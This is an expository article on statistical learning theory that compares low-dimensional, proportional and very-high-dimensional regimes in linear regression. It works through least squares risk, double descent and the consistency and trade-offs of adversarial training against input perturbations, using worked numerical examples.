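# Low-dimensional and high-dimensional regimes in statistical learning, and why robustness results depend on the regime

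## Sample size, dimension and consistency

Statistical learning is the study of how to infer a prediction rule from examples. Its theorems usually give the error that a method approaches as the number of training samples, n, grows without bound. They also need an assumption about the number of input coordinates, d, which can stay fixed, grow in proportion to n, or grow much faster than n. A method that finds the right answer under one of these assumptions can fail completely under another, so a theorem's usefulness depends on how well its limit matches the data.

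The relation between sample size n and dimension d matters for robustness, the ability of a model to stay accurate when someone tampers with its inputs. Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits a model to training inputs after the worst perturbation of a given size. In linear regression, it is the best method when n far exceeds d but no better than always predicting zero when d far exceeds n. Ordinary regression without an adversary shows the same kind of reversal, with formulas short enough to check by hand.

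### The linear model

Linear regression assumes that a response y is a weighted sum of the coordinates of an input x, plus noise: y = θ0·x + noise. Here θ0 is an unknown vector of d coefficients and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². In the simplest version, the inputs are Gaussian and isotropic, meaning their coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the inputs vary equally in every direction.

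The standard risk of an estimate θ̂ is its expected squared error on a fresh, unaltered test point. With isotropic inputs it equals σ² + ‖θ̂ − θ0‖², where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The σ² term comes from noise in the test response, and no predictor can remove it. The second term is the excess risk, which better estimation could reduce. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) includes σ² in the risk, while *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses "risk" for the excess alone.

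The null predictor, which sets every coefficient to zero and always predicts zero, is a useful baseline. Its excess risk is ‖θ0‖², so a method with a higher excess risk predicts worse than one that ignores the data.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to its target as the sample size n grows. In this model, that means its excess risk tends to zero. Consistency is a property of a sequence of problems, one for each n, not of a single dataset.

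The oldest estimator for the model is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. When d is at most n and the inputs are Gaussian, the solution is unique. When d exceeds n, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Such an exact fit is called interpolation. The usual choice among these vectors is the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. For example, if the only training point has input (1, 2) and response 5, the vectors (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it. Their squared norms are 25 and 5, and (1, 2) is the shortest of all the vectors that fit.

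Hastie and colleagues recall two standard facts that make the minimum-norm interpolator a natural choice. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, and its solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero. Gradient descent on the unpenalised squared error also converges to it when started from zero with a small enough step. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients stay in the span of those inputs, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit in that span. Anyone who fits a linear model with d > n this way therefore gets the minimum-norm interpolator, even if they did not choose it deliberately.

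### Three regimes

The low-dimensional regime is the limit in which the sample size n grows and the ratio γ = d/n goes to 0, where d is the dimension. It includes the classical case of fixed d, which is the setting of the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. Most textbook guarantees about estimators belong to this regime. The dimension may also grow, provided that it grows more slowly than n, as when d = √n.

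In the proportional regime n and d grow together and γ tends to a fixed positive number. Statisticians sometimes call this Kolmogorov asymptotics, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who used the limit in the 1960s to study a simple classifier. The classifier estimates the mean of each of two Gaussian classes and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Let Δ be the distance between the true means and let a be the limit of d divided by the number of samples per class. Balakrishnan (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the limiting error rate as

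Φ(−Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2a))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At a = 0 the expression reduces to Φ(−Δ/2), the error of someone who knows the true means. With Δ = 2, 400 coordinates and 800 samples per class, a is 0.5. The classical formula then predicts an error rate of 15.9%, and Kolmogorov's predicts 18.6%. The estimated means carry errors that do not vanish in the limit, because each new batch of samples arrives with new coordinates to estimate. A second root of the regime is random matrix theory, which Goldberg and Kercheval (2023), in *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector*, trace to a 1967 paper by Marčenko and Pastur on the eigenvalues of large sample covariance matrices.

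The very-high-dimensional regime is the limit in which γ goes to infinity. It comes mainly from the statistics of sparse models, in which only a few of the d coefficients are nonzero. In the preface to their textbook, Bühlmann and van de Geer reserve the word "high-dimensional" for problems with one or several orders of magnitude more unknown parameters than samples. Genetics has many such problems. For example, a study may use millions of genetic variants to try to explain a trait in a modest number of people. A typical condition in work on sparse models is that log(d)/n goes to 0, which lets d grow almost exponentially in n. Another line of work, which Goldberg and Kercheval date to 2005, keeps n fixed while d goes to infinity.

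The term "high-dimensional" often causes confusion because its definition varies. Balakrishnan applies it to limits in which d/n tends to a constant below one, a case that Bühlmann and van de Geer's definition would exclude. Two theorems about "high-dimensional" regression can therefore concern quite different situations, and readers can compare them by checking what each assumes about d/n.

### Least squares with more samples than coordinates

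Stack the training inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X. When d is below n, the error of least squares has a simple source. Substituting the model into the solution gives θ̂ − θ0 = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(noise), in which θ0 no longer appears. The estimator has no bias, and all of its error is noise that has passed through the inverse of XᵀX. Averaging over Gaussian inputs and noise gives

excess risk = σ² d/(n − d − 1), for d up to n − 2.

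Belkin and colleagues credit this formula to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman. The formula is exact for every finite n and d in its range.

When n = 1000 and σ² = ‖θ0‖² = 1, the signal and noise have equal strength and the null predictor has an excess risk of 1. Least squares has an excess risk of about 0.01 with 10 coordinates. With 500 coordinates its excess risk is 1.0, no better than predicting zero, and with 900 it is 9.1.

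The rise comes from the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. The true covariance matrix is the identity, so its eigenvalues all equal 1. Marčenko and Pastur found that in the proportional regime the sample eigenvalues stay spread out between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², however large n becomes. At γ = 0.01 the range is 0.81 to 1.21. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.086 to 2.91, and at γ = 0.9 its lower end is 0.0026. Least squares divides by these eigenvalues, so in directions where the training inputs vary very little and the eigenvalues are small, a small amount of noise in the responses causes a large error in the estimate.

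### Least squares with more coordinates than samples

Once d exceeds n, least squares means the minimum-norm interpolator, and a bias joins the variance. For d of at least n + 2 the exact result of Belkin and colleagues is

excess risk = (1 − n/d)‖θ0‖² + σ² n/(d − n − 1).

The interpolator lies in the span of the n training inputs, an n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so it can recover only the part of θ0 inside that subspace. Isotropic Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average the subspace captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of θ0. The first term is the remaining squared length. The second term comes from the noise and is the formula for d below n with the roles of n and d exchanged. It falls as d grows because, as Hastie and colleagues explain, more columns in X allow the fit to be spread over more coefficients, so the shortest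 vector that reproduces the same responses gets shorter.

In the running example, the excess risk is 1.5 at d = 2000 and 1.0 at d = 100,000. The null predictor also has an excess risk of 1.0, and the fitted model at d = 100,000 is almost the same as the null predictor. The squared norm of the fitted coefficients averages about 0.02, compared with 1 for θ0, so predictions on new inputs are close to zero.

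The same model still reproduces all 1000 training responses exactly. A training input in 100,000 dimensions has a squared length of about 100,000, so adding a tiny multiple of that input to the coefficients is enough to make the prediction match its response. Two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal in this many dimensions, so each of these adjustments barely changes the prediction at a new test point. Interpolators can still predict well when the inputs have unequal variances, but that case needs a finer notion of dimension than the count d.

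### What happens to consistency

The two formulas settle the question of consistency in each regime. When γ goes to 0 the excess risk behaves like σ²d/n and vanishes, so least squares is consistent, whether d is fixed or grows slowly. In the proportional regime, as Hastie and colleagues show, it converges to

σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, and ‖θ0‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

These are the exact formulas without the −1 in the denominators, which becomes negligible as n and d grow. With noise present, neither expression is zero. In the example, the excess risk is 1.002 with 1,000 samples and 500 coordinates, and 1.000002 with a million samples and 500,000 coordinates. As γ goes to infinity, the excess risk tends to ‖θ0‖², so by this measure the data provide no benefit in the limit.

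Consistency fails here partly because nothing is known about θ0 except its length. Balakrishnan notes that one can often estimate an unstructured vector or matrix consistently in low dimensions but may be unable to in high dimensions, and that the remedy is to assume structure, such as a θ0 with few nonzero entries. So the failure above applies to least squares on an unstructured problem, and a different estimator can be consistent when θ0 is sparse.

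The comparison with the null predictor also depends on the signal-to-noise ratio ‖θ0‖²/σ², as Hastie and colleagues show. When the ratio is 1 or less, the minimum-norm interpolator has a higher excess risk than the null predictor at every γ above 1, and the gap shrinks toward zero as γ grows. When the ratio is 5, the interpolator has the lower excess risk once γ exceeds 1.25. Among values of γ above 1, its excess risk is lowest at about 1.8, where it is about 3.5σ², compared with 5σ² for the null predictor. As γ increases further, the interpolator's excess risk rises back toward 5σ².

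### The peak at d = n

Neither formula covers d equal to n − 1, n or n + 1, where the expected risk is infinite. Each particular dataset gives a finite error with probability one, but datasets with a nearly singular X are common enough, and their errors large enough, to make the average diverge. For d ≥ n, the noise term in Belkin and colleagues' calculation involves the average of 1/χ², where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom. That average is finite only with three or more degrees of freedom, so the formula for d above n starts at d = n + 2.

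On either side of the gap, the risk is finite but very large. In the running example it is 110 at d = 990 and 111 at d = 1010. A curve that rises to a peak near d = n and then falls again is called double descent. The name refers to a fuller version of the curve, seen in neural networks and other models, in which the risk falls as the model gains parameters, rises to the peak, and then falls a second time. Belkin, Hsu and two co-authors proposed this fuller curve as a general description of test error. Studies of linear models and neural networks had reported the peak since about 1990.

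In the running example, changing d changes the problem, because θ0 gains coordinates as d grows while its length stays the same. Belkin and colleagues also treat the situation practitioners face, where the data have a fixed set of coordinates and the analyst decides how many to use. With 100 coordinates, 40 samples, ‖θ0‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula for a random selection of coordinates gives a standard risk of 1.04 when the model uses none. The risk rises as coordinates are added, is infinite around 40, and falls to about 0.67 when the model uses all 100. The largest model is best here because any coordinates a model leaves out act as extra noise. This result depends on the analyst not knowing which coordinates matter. An analyst who could add them in order of importance would do best with 40 or fewer.

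The peak also appears when the dimension is fixed and the sample grows, so more data can increase the risk. With d = 500 and, as before, σ² = ‖θ0‖² = 1, the excess risk is 1.5 at n = 250, 54 at n = 490, 1.0 at n = 1000 and 0.11 at n = 5000. The risk is so high at n = 490 because fitting 490 noisy responses exactly with 500 coefficients leaves little freedom to keep the coefficients small. Requiring an exact fit causes the peak. Hastie and colleagues show that, in the isotropic model, ridge regression with the best λ has a lower risk than the minimum-norm solution at every γ and removes the peak.

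### A regime is an approximation

A real dataset has a fixed n and d. A dataset of 1,000 samples with 500 coordinates each belongs both to a sequence in which d stays at 500 as n grows and to one in which d is always half of n. Least squares is consistent along the first sequence and inconsistent along the second. Goldberg and Kercheval make the general point that placing a finite problem in an asymptotic regime requires deciding how the model extends as it grows, and that for any regime with growing d this means specifying a whole sequence of models.

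In practice, we need to know which limit gives the best approximation at the actual n and d. In the Gaussian model, we can check this with the exact formula. For n = 1000 and σ² = ‖θ0‖² = 1, the table compares the exact excess risk with each regime's approximation: σ²d/n for the low-dimensional regime, the formula in γ for the proportional one, and the null risk for the very-high-dimensional one.

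| d | Exact | Low-dimensional | Proportional | Very-high-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 500 | 1.002 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 900 | 9.09 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 1 |
| 990 | 110 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |
| 2000 | 1.501 | not applicable | 1.500 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.011 | not applicable | 1.011 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | not applicable | 1.000 | 1 |

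The low-dimensional value is accurate at 10 coordinates, 10% too low at 100 and wrong by a factor of two at 500. The very-high-dimensional value is useful from about 10,000 coordinates upwards; its agreement at d = 500 is a coincidence of the chosen signal strength. The proportional formula is accurate at almost all dimensions except near d = n, where the dropped −1 matters. For more complicated estimators, however, results in the proportional regime tend to need stronger assumptions about the inputs and to end in equations that must be solved numerically, while the other two limits often give a short formula.

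Few estimators have an exact finite-sample formula, so researchers usually simulate instead. They draw data from the assumed model at a realistic n and d, and compare the measured risk with the limit. Hastie and colleagues did this with n = 200, and the simulated risks followed the limiting curves. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of test in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, with n = 1000, for ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator. The predictions closely matched both the standard risk and the risk under attack. This is good evidence that a few hundred samples are enough for the proportional limit to be accurate in such models.

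A simulation of this sort tests only the limit, not the model's assumptions. Some of those assumptions can be relaxed without changing the results. The limits that Hastie and colleagues derive hold without Gaussian inputs, as long as the coordinates are independent and have equal variances and tails that are not too heavy. For γ below 1, even correlations between the coordinates leave the limiting risk unchanged. Above 1, the covariance matters a great deal. If θ0 points along the directions in which the inputs vary most, the risk can keep falling as γ increases, instead of approaching the null predictor's risk as it does in the isotropic case.

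With real data one can also refit the model on part of the sample and measure the test error. With 10 coordinates, halving n from 1000 to 500 doubles the excess risk from 0.010 to 0.020, as the low-dimensional approximation predicts. With 100,000 coordinates, the same halving leaves the excess risk almost unchanged. With 500 coordinates, it makes n equal to the number of coordinates, where the excess risk peaks. The noise level σ² is usually unknown, but it adds the same amount to the test error at every sample size, so it cancels when one takes the difference between two test errors.

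The ratio d/n alone does not always determine which approximation fits. Goldberg and Kercheval consider a year of daily returns, about 252 observations, on some 500 stocks. They get useful corrections from theory in which n stays fixed and d goes to infinity, even though a ratio near 2 suggests the proportional regime. They hold that the choice of regime depends on the details of the application. In their model a single common factor drives all the stocks, and each additional stock adds information about it. To test how large d must be for the theory to apply, they simulated 40 observations of between 50 and 500 variables and measured how much their method improved the estimated direction of the factor. For a factor at a moderate angle to the direction that weights all variables equally, the average gain was 0.066 radians with 50 variables and 0.069 with 500, so the model already behaved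 at d/n = 1.25 much as it does in the limit of infinite dimension.

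## Adversarial risk, and what adversarial training achieves with ample data

Adversarial risk is the expected squared error on a fresh test point after an attacker adds the worst perturbation of size at most ε to the input. The attacker knows the coefficients θ, the input x and the response y, but can change only x. Adversarial training minimises the same worst-case error, averaged over the training points.

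Both definitions place a maximisation inside an average. Practitioners can only approximate this maximisation for neural networks, but it has an exact solution for a linear model. That solution reduces adversarial risk to a short formula, which shows what adversarial training achieves when n far exceeds d.

### The worst perturbation of a linear model

Let r = y − θ·x be the residual, the model's error before any attack. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the prediction by θ·δ, so the error becomes r − θ·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the attacker can move the prediction: |θ·δ| is at most ‖θ‖‖δ‖, and therefore at most ε‖θ‖. The attacker reaches this limit by pointing δ along θ or directly against it. One of these two directions pushes the prediction further from y, and choosing it gives an error of size |r| + ε‖θ‖. Hence

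max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − θ·(x + δ))² = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)².

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) describes the calculation as a game in which the learner commits to θ and the adversary then responds. For example, if θ = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = 8, the prediction is 7 and the squared error is 1. With ε = 0.5, the adversary uses the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4) to lower the prediction by ε‖θ‖₂ = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which raises the squared error to 3.5² = 12.25.

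A perturbation's size can be measured in norms other than the Euclidean norm. An ℓ∞ attack, common in work on images, lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for any norm, with ‖θ‖ replaced by the dual norm of θ, which is the largest value of θ·δ over perturbations δ of size at most one. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the example, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 moves the prediction by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 and raises the squared error to 20.25. Attacks below are Euclidean unless the text names another norm.

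Averaging the squared expression over the training data and multiplying it out gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

mean of rᵢ² + 2ε‖θ‖ × (mean of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖θ‖².

This loss is convex in θ. Its last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². The middle term, which ridge regression lacks, penalises the norm itself rather than its square, with a weight that depends on how badly the model fits. Unlike the squared norm, the norm rises from θ = 0 with a nonzero slope, so if ε is large enough, the penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the data and adversarial training sets every coefficient to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the responses.

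### Adversarial risk under Gaussian data

For the population version, suppose that inputs and noise are Gaussian and the inputs isotropic. The residual at a test point is then Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is the standard risk S(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ0‖². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Taking expectations term by term gives

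adversarial risk = S(θ) + 2ε√(2/π) ‖θ‖ √S(θ) + ε²‖θ‖².

Javanmard and colleagues prove this formula for isotropic inputs. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) gives it for inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, with (θ − θ0)ᵀΣ(θ − θ0) in place of ‖θ − θ0‖². The paper also gives it for ℓ∞ attacks, with the ℓ1 norm of θ in place of ‖θ‖.

In the isotropic case, the adversarial risk depends on θ only through its distance from the true coefficient vector and its length. A longer θ lets an attacker change the prediction more, even if θ is the true vector. The cross term depends on both distance and length, because the same change in a prediction increases the loss more when the prediction is already wrong. This term is proportional to ε, while the other attack terms are proportional to ε², so it is the largest attack term when the attack is weak.

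### The running example

The running example has ‖θ0‖ = σ = 1 and isotropic inputs, and here ε = 0.5. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

The true vector θ0 has the lowest possible standard risk, 1. The attack adds 0.80 through the cross term and 0.25 through the squared term, for an adversarial risk of about 2.05. The null predictor has zero coefficients and ignores its input, so the attack cannot change its predictions, and its standard and adversarial risks are both 2. Under this attack, predicting zero therefore has a slightly lower risk than using the true coefficients.

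Adversarial risk is lowest between these two choices. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing along θ0 is closest to θ0, so it has the lowest standard risk and therefore the lowest adversarial risk. The minimizer is thus a multiple of θ0, about 0.52 θ0, where adversarial risk is about 1.76 and standard risk is about 1.23. Shrinking the coefficients by almost half raises standard risk by 0.23 but reduces the risk added by the attack from about 1.05 to 0.53.

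| ε | Best vector | Its standard risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of θ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 θ0 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 θ0 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 θ0 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 θ0 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 |

The best vector reaches zero before ε = 1. To find where, start at θ = 0 and move a small distance t towards θ0. The standard risk falls by about 2t‖θ0‖, and the cross term rises by about 2tε√(2/π) v, where v² = ‖θ0‖² + σ² is the variance of the response. Moving away from zero stops paying when the rise is at least as large as the fall. Because the risk is convex, this local comparison settles the matter everywhere, and the null predictor is optimal when

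ε ≥ √(π/2) ‖θ0‖/v.

In the running example the threshold is about 0.89, and it can never exceed √(π/2), about 1.25, however strong the signal. An attack of this size is small relative to the whole input, since an isotropic input in 10,000 dimensions has a length of about 100. But the attacker only needs to change the informative part of the input, θ0·x. This has a standard deviation of ‖θ0‖ in any dimension, and an attack of size ε along θ0 shifts it by ε‖θ0‖. An attack with ε = 1.25 therefore shifts it by 1.25 standard deviations.

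The threshold also agrees with the finite-sample condition of Ribeiro and colleagues when data are ample. As n grows with d fixed, Xᵀy/n tends to θ0 and the mean absolute response tends to √(2/π) v, so their ratio tends to the expression above. With n = 1000 in the running example, the finite-sample threshold is about 0.90 for d = 10 but about 1.5 for d = 1000, because noise then makes up most of the length of Xᵀy/n. With d = 1000, adversarial training would therefore keep nonzero coefficients at attack sizes for which the null predictor is best.

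### The trade-off curve with unlimited data

At ε = 0.5, no vector has both a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 1.76. Javanmard and colleagues describe the trade-off by minimising λ times the standard risk plus the adversarial risk, for every weight λ ≥ 0. The solutions are Pareto optimal, so no other coefficient vector lowers one risk without raising the other. Each has the form θ0/(1 + c), where c depends on λ, ε and the signal-to-noise ratio. No linear predictor can do better than the resulting trade-off curve, regardless of how much data or computing power is used to train it.

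In the running example, the curve starts at θ0, where the standard risk is 1 and the adversarial risk is 2.05, and ends at 0.52 θ0, where they are 1.23 and 1.76. Near θ0, a little shrinkage barely raises the standard risk but immediately lowers the adversarial risk. At 0.75 θ0 the risks are 1.06 and 1.82, so shrinking this far achieves almost four-fifths of the available reduction in adversarial risk with about a quarter of the full increase in standard risk. Shrinking the rest of the way to 0.52 θ0 adds only the last fifth or so of the reduction but causes most of the increase in standard risk.

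One can move along the curve by training with a smaller radius than the attacker's. With unlimited data, training at radius 0.25 gives the vector 0.78 θ0. This vector has a standard risk of 1.05 and an adversarial risk of about 1.84 against an attack of radius 0.5. Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training can reach every point of the curve in this way. Their theorem first lets n and d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, then lets that ratio go to infinity. In simulations with d = 1000 and the running example's signal, noise and attack levels, the risks of gradient descent moved towards the curve as n/d increased.

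When the inputs are not isotropic, the best vector is no longer a multiple of θ0. Xing, Song and Cheng show that it has the form (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ0 for some κ ≥ 0, which is ridge-type shrinkage. If the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, κ = 1 keeps 80% of the first coefficient and 20% of the second. Shrinkage is stronger in low-variance directions because a coefficient there does little for the accuracy of ordinary predictions but gives the attacker as much leverage as a coefficient of the same size in any other direction.

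### Attacks that leave the true answer unchanged

The poor result for θ0 depends on defining the attack so that the response stays fixed when the attacker changes the input. The attacker's best move against θ0 is along θ0, which changes the true mean response, θ0·x, by ε‖θ0‖. The model's prediction changes by the same amount, but it incurs a loss because it is still compared with the old response.

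Judging predictions on altered inputs against the original response is reasonable when an attacker falsifies a sensor reading but leaves the measured object unchanged. The original response is still correct, so a model that follows the false reading makes a real error. If the attacker changes the object itself, the correct response may change too, and a correct prediction would then count as a mistake under this definition.

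A label-preserving attack is a perturbation δ that leaves the true answer unchanged. In the linear model this means θ0·δ = 0, so δ must be perpendicular to θ0. Some papers call such attacks "consistent", a usage unrelated to consistent estimators. An unrestricted attack may use any δ of size at most ε.

The earlier derivation also applies to label-preserving attacks, except that the attacker can exploit only the part of θ orthogonal to θ0. The length of that part therefore replaces ‖θ‖ in the formula. This length is zero for θ0 and its multiples, so their adversarial risk equals their standard risk at every ε. The true vector θ0 then minimises both risks, and the trade-off with unlimited data disappears.

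With a finite sample, an estimate usually has some error at right angles to θ0, which a label-preserving attacker can exploit. In the running example with n = 1000 and d = 10, an attack of size 0.5 raises the risk of least squares from 1.01 to about 1.09 if the attack preserves labels, and to about 2.06 if it is unrestricted. The loss of robustness under label-preserving attacks comes entirely from estimation error, and vanishes with it as the sample grows. However, a defender cannot restrict training to label-preserving attacks, because that requires knowing θ0.

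The optimal predictor also depends on whether the error includes response noise. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) allows unrestricted attacks but measures the error against θ0·x rather than y. With isotropic inputs, θ0 then remains optimal up to ε = √(2/π), about 0.80, and the null predictor becomes optimal at about 1.25. When the error includes response noise, any positive ε moves the optimum away from θ0. The difference comes from the cross term in the adversarial risk. Without response noise, this term is proportional to ‖θ‖‖θ − θ0‖, which has a sharp corner at θ0 that keeps the minimum there until the attack is strong enough. Noise smooths the corner, so even a weak attack shifts the minimum. Whether robustness must reduce accuracy in linear regression can therefore depend on how the loss is defined, even at the same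 ε.

### Convergence of adversarial training in low dimensions

The calculations so far concern the population risk, which nobody can observe. Xing, Song and Cheng study gradient descent on a finite sample. Each step of their algorithm computes the worst perturbation of every training input for the current coefficients, then updates the coefficients while holding those perturbations fixed.

The risk contains ‖θ‖, which has a kink at θ = 0, just as |t| does at t = 0. The worst perturbation points along θ or against it, so it reverses when θ crosses zero, however small θ is. Near zero, the gradient of the cross term has length about 2ε√(2/π) v instead of shrinking to zero. If the minimum lies at zero, gradient descent with a fixed step size repeatedly overshoots it. Smoothing the loss function or the model does not help, because the kink comes from the attack.

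Xing, Song and Cheng instead weaken the attack where it is unstable. Let g be the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is 2|r|‖θ‖ here. They multiply the worst perturbation by

g/√(g² + ξ²),

where ξ is a small positive number. When g is much larger than ξ, the factor is close to one and the attack keeps nearly its full strength. When g is much smaller than ξ, the attack fades to nothing, and so does the jump in its direction. A smaller ξ gives a better approximation to the true attack but a sharper bend near zero, so the algorithm needs smaller steps and more of them.

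Their theorem assumes Gaussian data, a fixed ε and input covariances with eigenvalues bounded away from zero and infinity. It requires that

(log n) √(d²/n) → 0.

They let ξ/v² shrink at the same rate as this expression. Training starts from coefficients with norm at most a constant times v and runs for about (v²/ξ) log log n steps, with a step size proportional to ξ/v². With probability tending to one, the difference between the adversarial risk under the smoothed attack and the lowest possible adversarial risk tends to zero relative to v². The distance between the coefficients and θ*, the minimiser of the population adversarial risk, also tends to zero relative to v.

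Adversarial training is therefore consistent in this regime, but its target is θ* rather than θ0. In the running example it converges to 0.52 θ0, and no amount of data brings its standard risk below 1.23. Least squares converges to θ0, with a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. The paper also proves a similar result for two-layer neural networks, and shows that when d far exceeds n, adversarial training ends up with the same risk as the null predictor.

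The theorem requires d to grow more slowly than √n, which is stricter than d/n → 0. For example, d = √n belongs to the low-dimensional regime but falls outside the theorem. The extra factor of d arises because the proof requires the sample gradient to stay close to the population gradient uniformly over all coefficient vectors in a ball. The condition is sufficient, and the theorem leaves open whether the result also holds when d grows at a rate between √n and n.

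In one simulation, Xing, Song and Cheng used d = 10, n = 1000, isotropic inputs, σ = 1, a θ0 whose coordinates are all one, and ε = 3. The training and test losses fluctuated throughout the run with the exact attack but fell smoothly with ξ = 0.05. The expression in the theorem's condition is about 2.2 at this n and d, far from zero, so the smoothing can work outside the range where the theorem gives strong assurance.

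With ε = 3, this simulation tests little besides optimisation. For this θ0, the null predictor, which ignores its inputs, is optimal once ε reaches about 1.2, so the algorithm was moving towards that predictor. Even arbitrarily close to this minimum, the population risk rises by at least 9.5 per unit of distance, which explains why the unsmoothed algorithm could not settle. A second simulation, with the same model and ε = 0.5, is more informative about learning. According to the formula, the optimum is now about 0.81 θ0, with a standard risk of 1.34 and an adversarial risk of 5.4, compared with adversarial risks of 6.0 for θ0 and 11 for the null predictor. Over 100 repetitions, the adversarial test loss came close to the optimum, while the standard test loss stayed above 1, as the theory predicts.

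### Rates and limiting distributions

The convergence theorem does not give the rate at which the error shrinks. Xing, Zhang and Cheng prove a limit on how fast it can shrink for any estimator of θ*, which they define as the minimiser of the risk without response noise. Their minimax lower bound shows that if ‖θ0‖ may be as large as R, every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least order d/n times the larger of σ² and R².

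This bound stays positive when σ = 0, but in ordinary regression θ0 can be recovered exactly from noiseless responses once n reaches d. Robust estimation has a source of error that ordinary regression lacks, because θ* also depends on the covariance of the inputs, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of that covariance.

Their own estimator attains this rate without adversarial training. It first estimates θ0 by least squares and Σ by the sample covariance matrix, then plugs both into the formula for the adversarial risk and minimises the result. It is consistent when d(log n)/n → 0, a much weaker condition than the one for adversarial training, and its squared error is of order v²d/n. This suggests that θ* is learnable over nearly the whole low-dimensional regime, and that the √n limit may come from the proof for adversarial training rather than from the problem itself. However, the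 plug-in method relies more heavily on Gaussian data, because its formula uses the constant √(2/π). Adversarial training doesn't need this formula, and Xing, Song and Cheng note that their convergence result for it extends to other input distributions with light enough tails.

An estimator with a good convergence rate can still have a large error at moderate sample sizes. Xing, Zhang and Cheng simulated 300 samples with 50 correlated inputs, a non-sparse θ0 of length one, and ε = 0.5, treating Σ as known. The plug-in estimator's average adversarial risk was 0.85, much closer to the null predictor's 1.00 than to the minimum of 0.25. This is largely because of the sharp corner in their risk. Near the corner, the excess adversarial risk is proportional to the estimation error rather than to its square, so it shrinks like √(d/n) instead of d/n. Including response noise in the loss removes the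 corner, and the excess risk then shrinks with the square of the error if the optimum is not zero.

For fixed d, the same authors show that √n times the plug-in estimator's error approaches a Gaussian distribution when ε is strictly between the threshold where θ* leaves θ0 and the threshold where it reaches zero. This result can be used to construct confidence intervals for θ*. In a test with two coordinates, 1,000 samples and 1,000 repetitions, nominal 95% intervals contained θ* close to 95% of the time for ε below about 1.9. Above that value, θ* was almost zero and coverage drifted slightly from 95%.

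Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, derive limiting distributions for the adversarial training estimator, also with d fixed. They let the radius shrink as the sample size n grows, with ε = η/n^k for positive constants η and k, so that θ* approaches the true vector θ0, which is the target. The estimator then has a random error of order 1/√n and a bias of order ε from the attack.

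If k is above 1/2, the bias is negligible and the limit is the same as without an attack. If k is below 1/2, the bias dominates and the estimate approaches θ0 at the slower rate n^(−k). At k = 1/2, the bias and the random error both affect the limit. For Euclidean attacks in the isotropic Gaussian model, their result then implies that √n(θ̂ − θ0) approaches a Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, shifted towards zero by √(2/π) ησ. With η = σ = 1, the shift is 0.80, slightly less than one standard deviation. For ℓ∞ attacks at k = 1/2, the limit also gives positive probability to an estimate of exactly zero when the true coefficient is zero.

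They simulated ℓ∞ adversarial training to show the effect of the radius, using ten coordinates, three of them nonzero, a noise variance of 0.01 and η = 1, and measured the estimate's distance from θ0. As n rose from 100 to 1,000, the distance fell from 0.57 to 0.24 for k = 1/3, from 0.24 to 0.05 for k = 1/2, and from 0.09 to 0.03 for k = 1.

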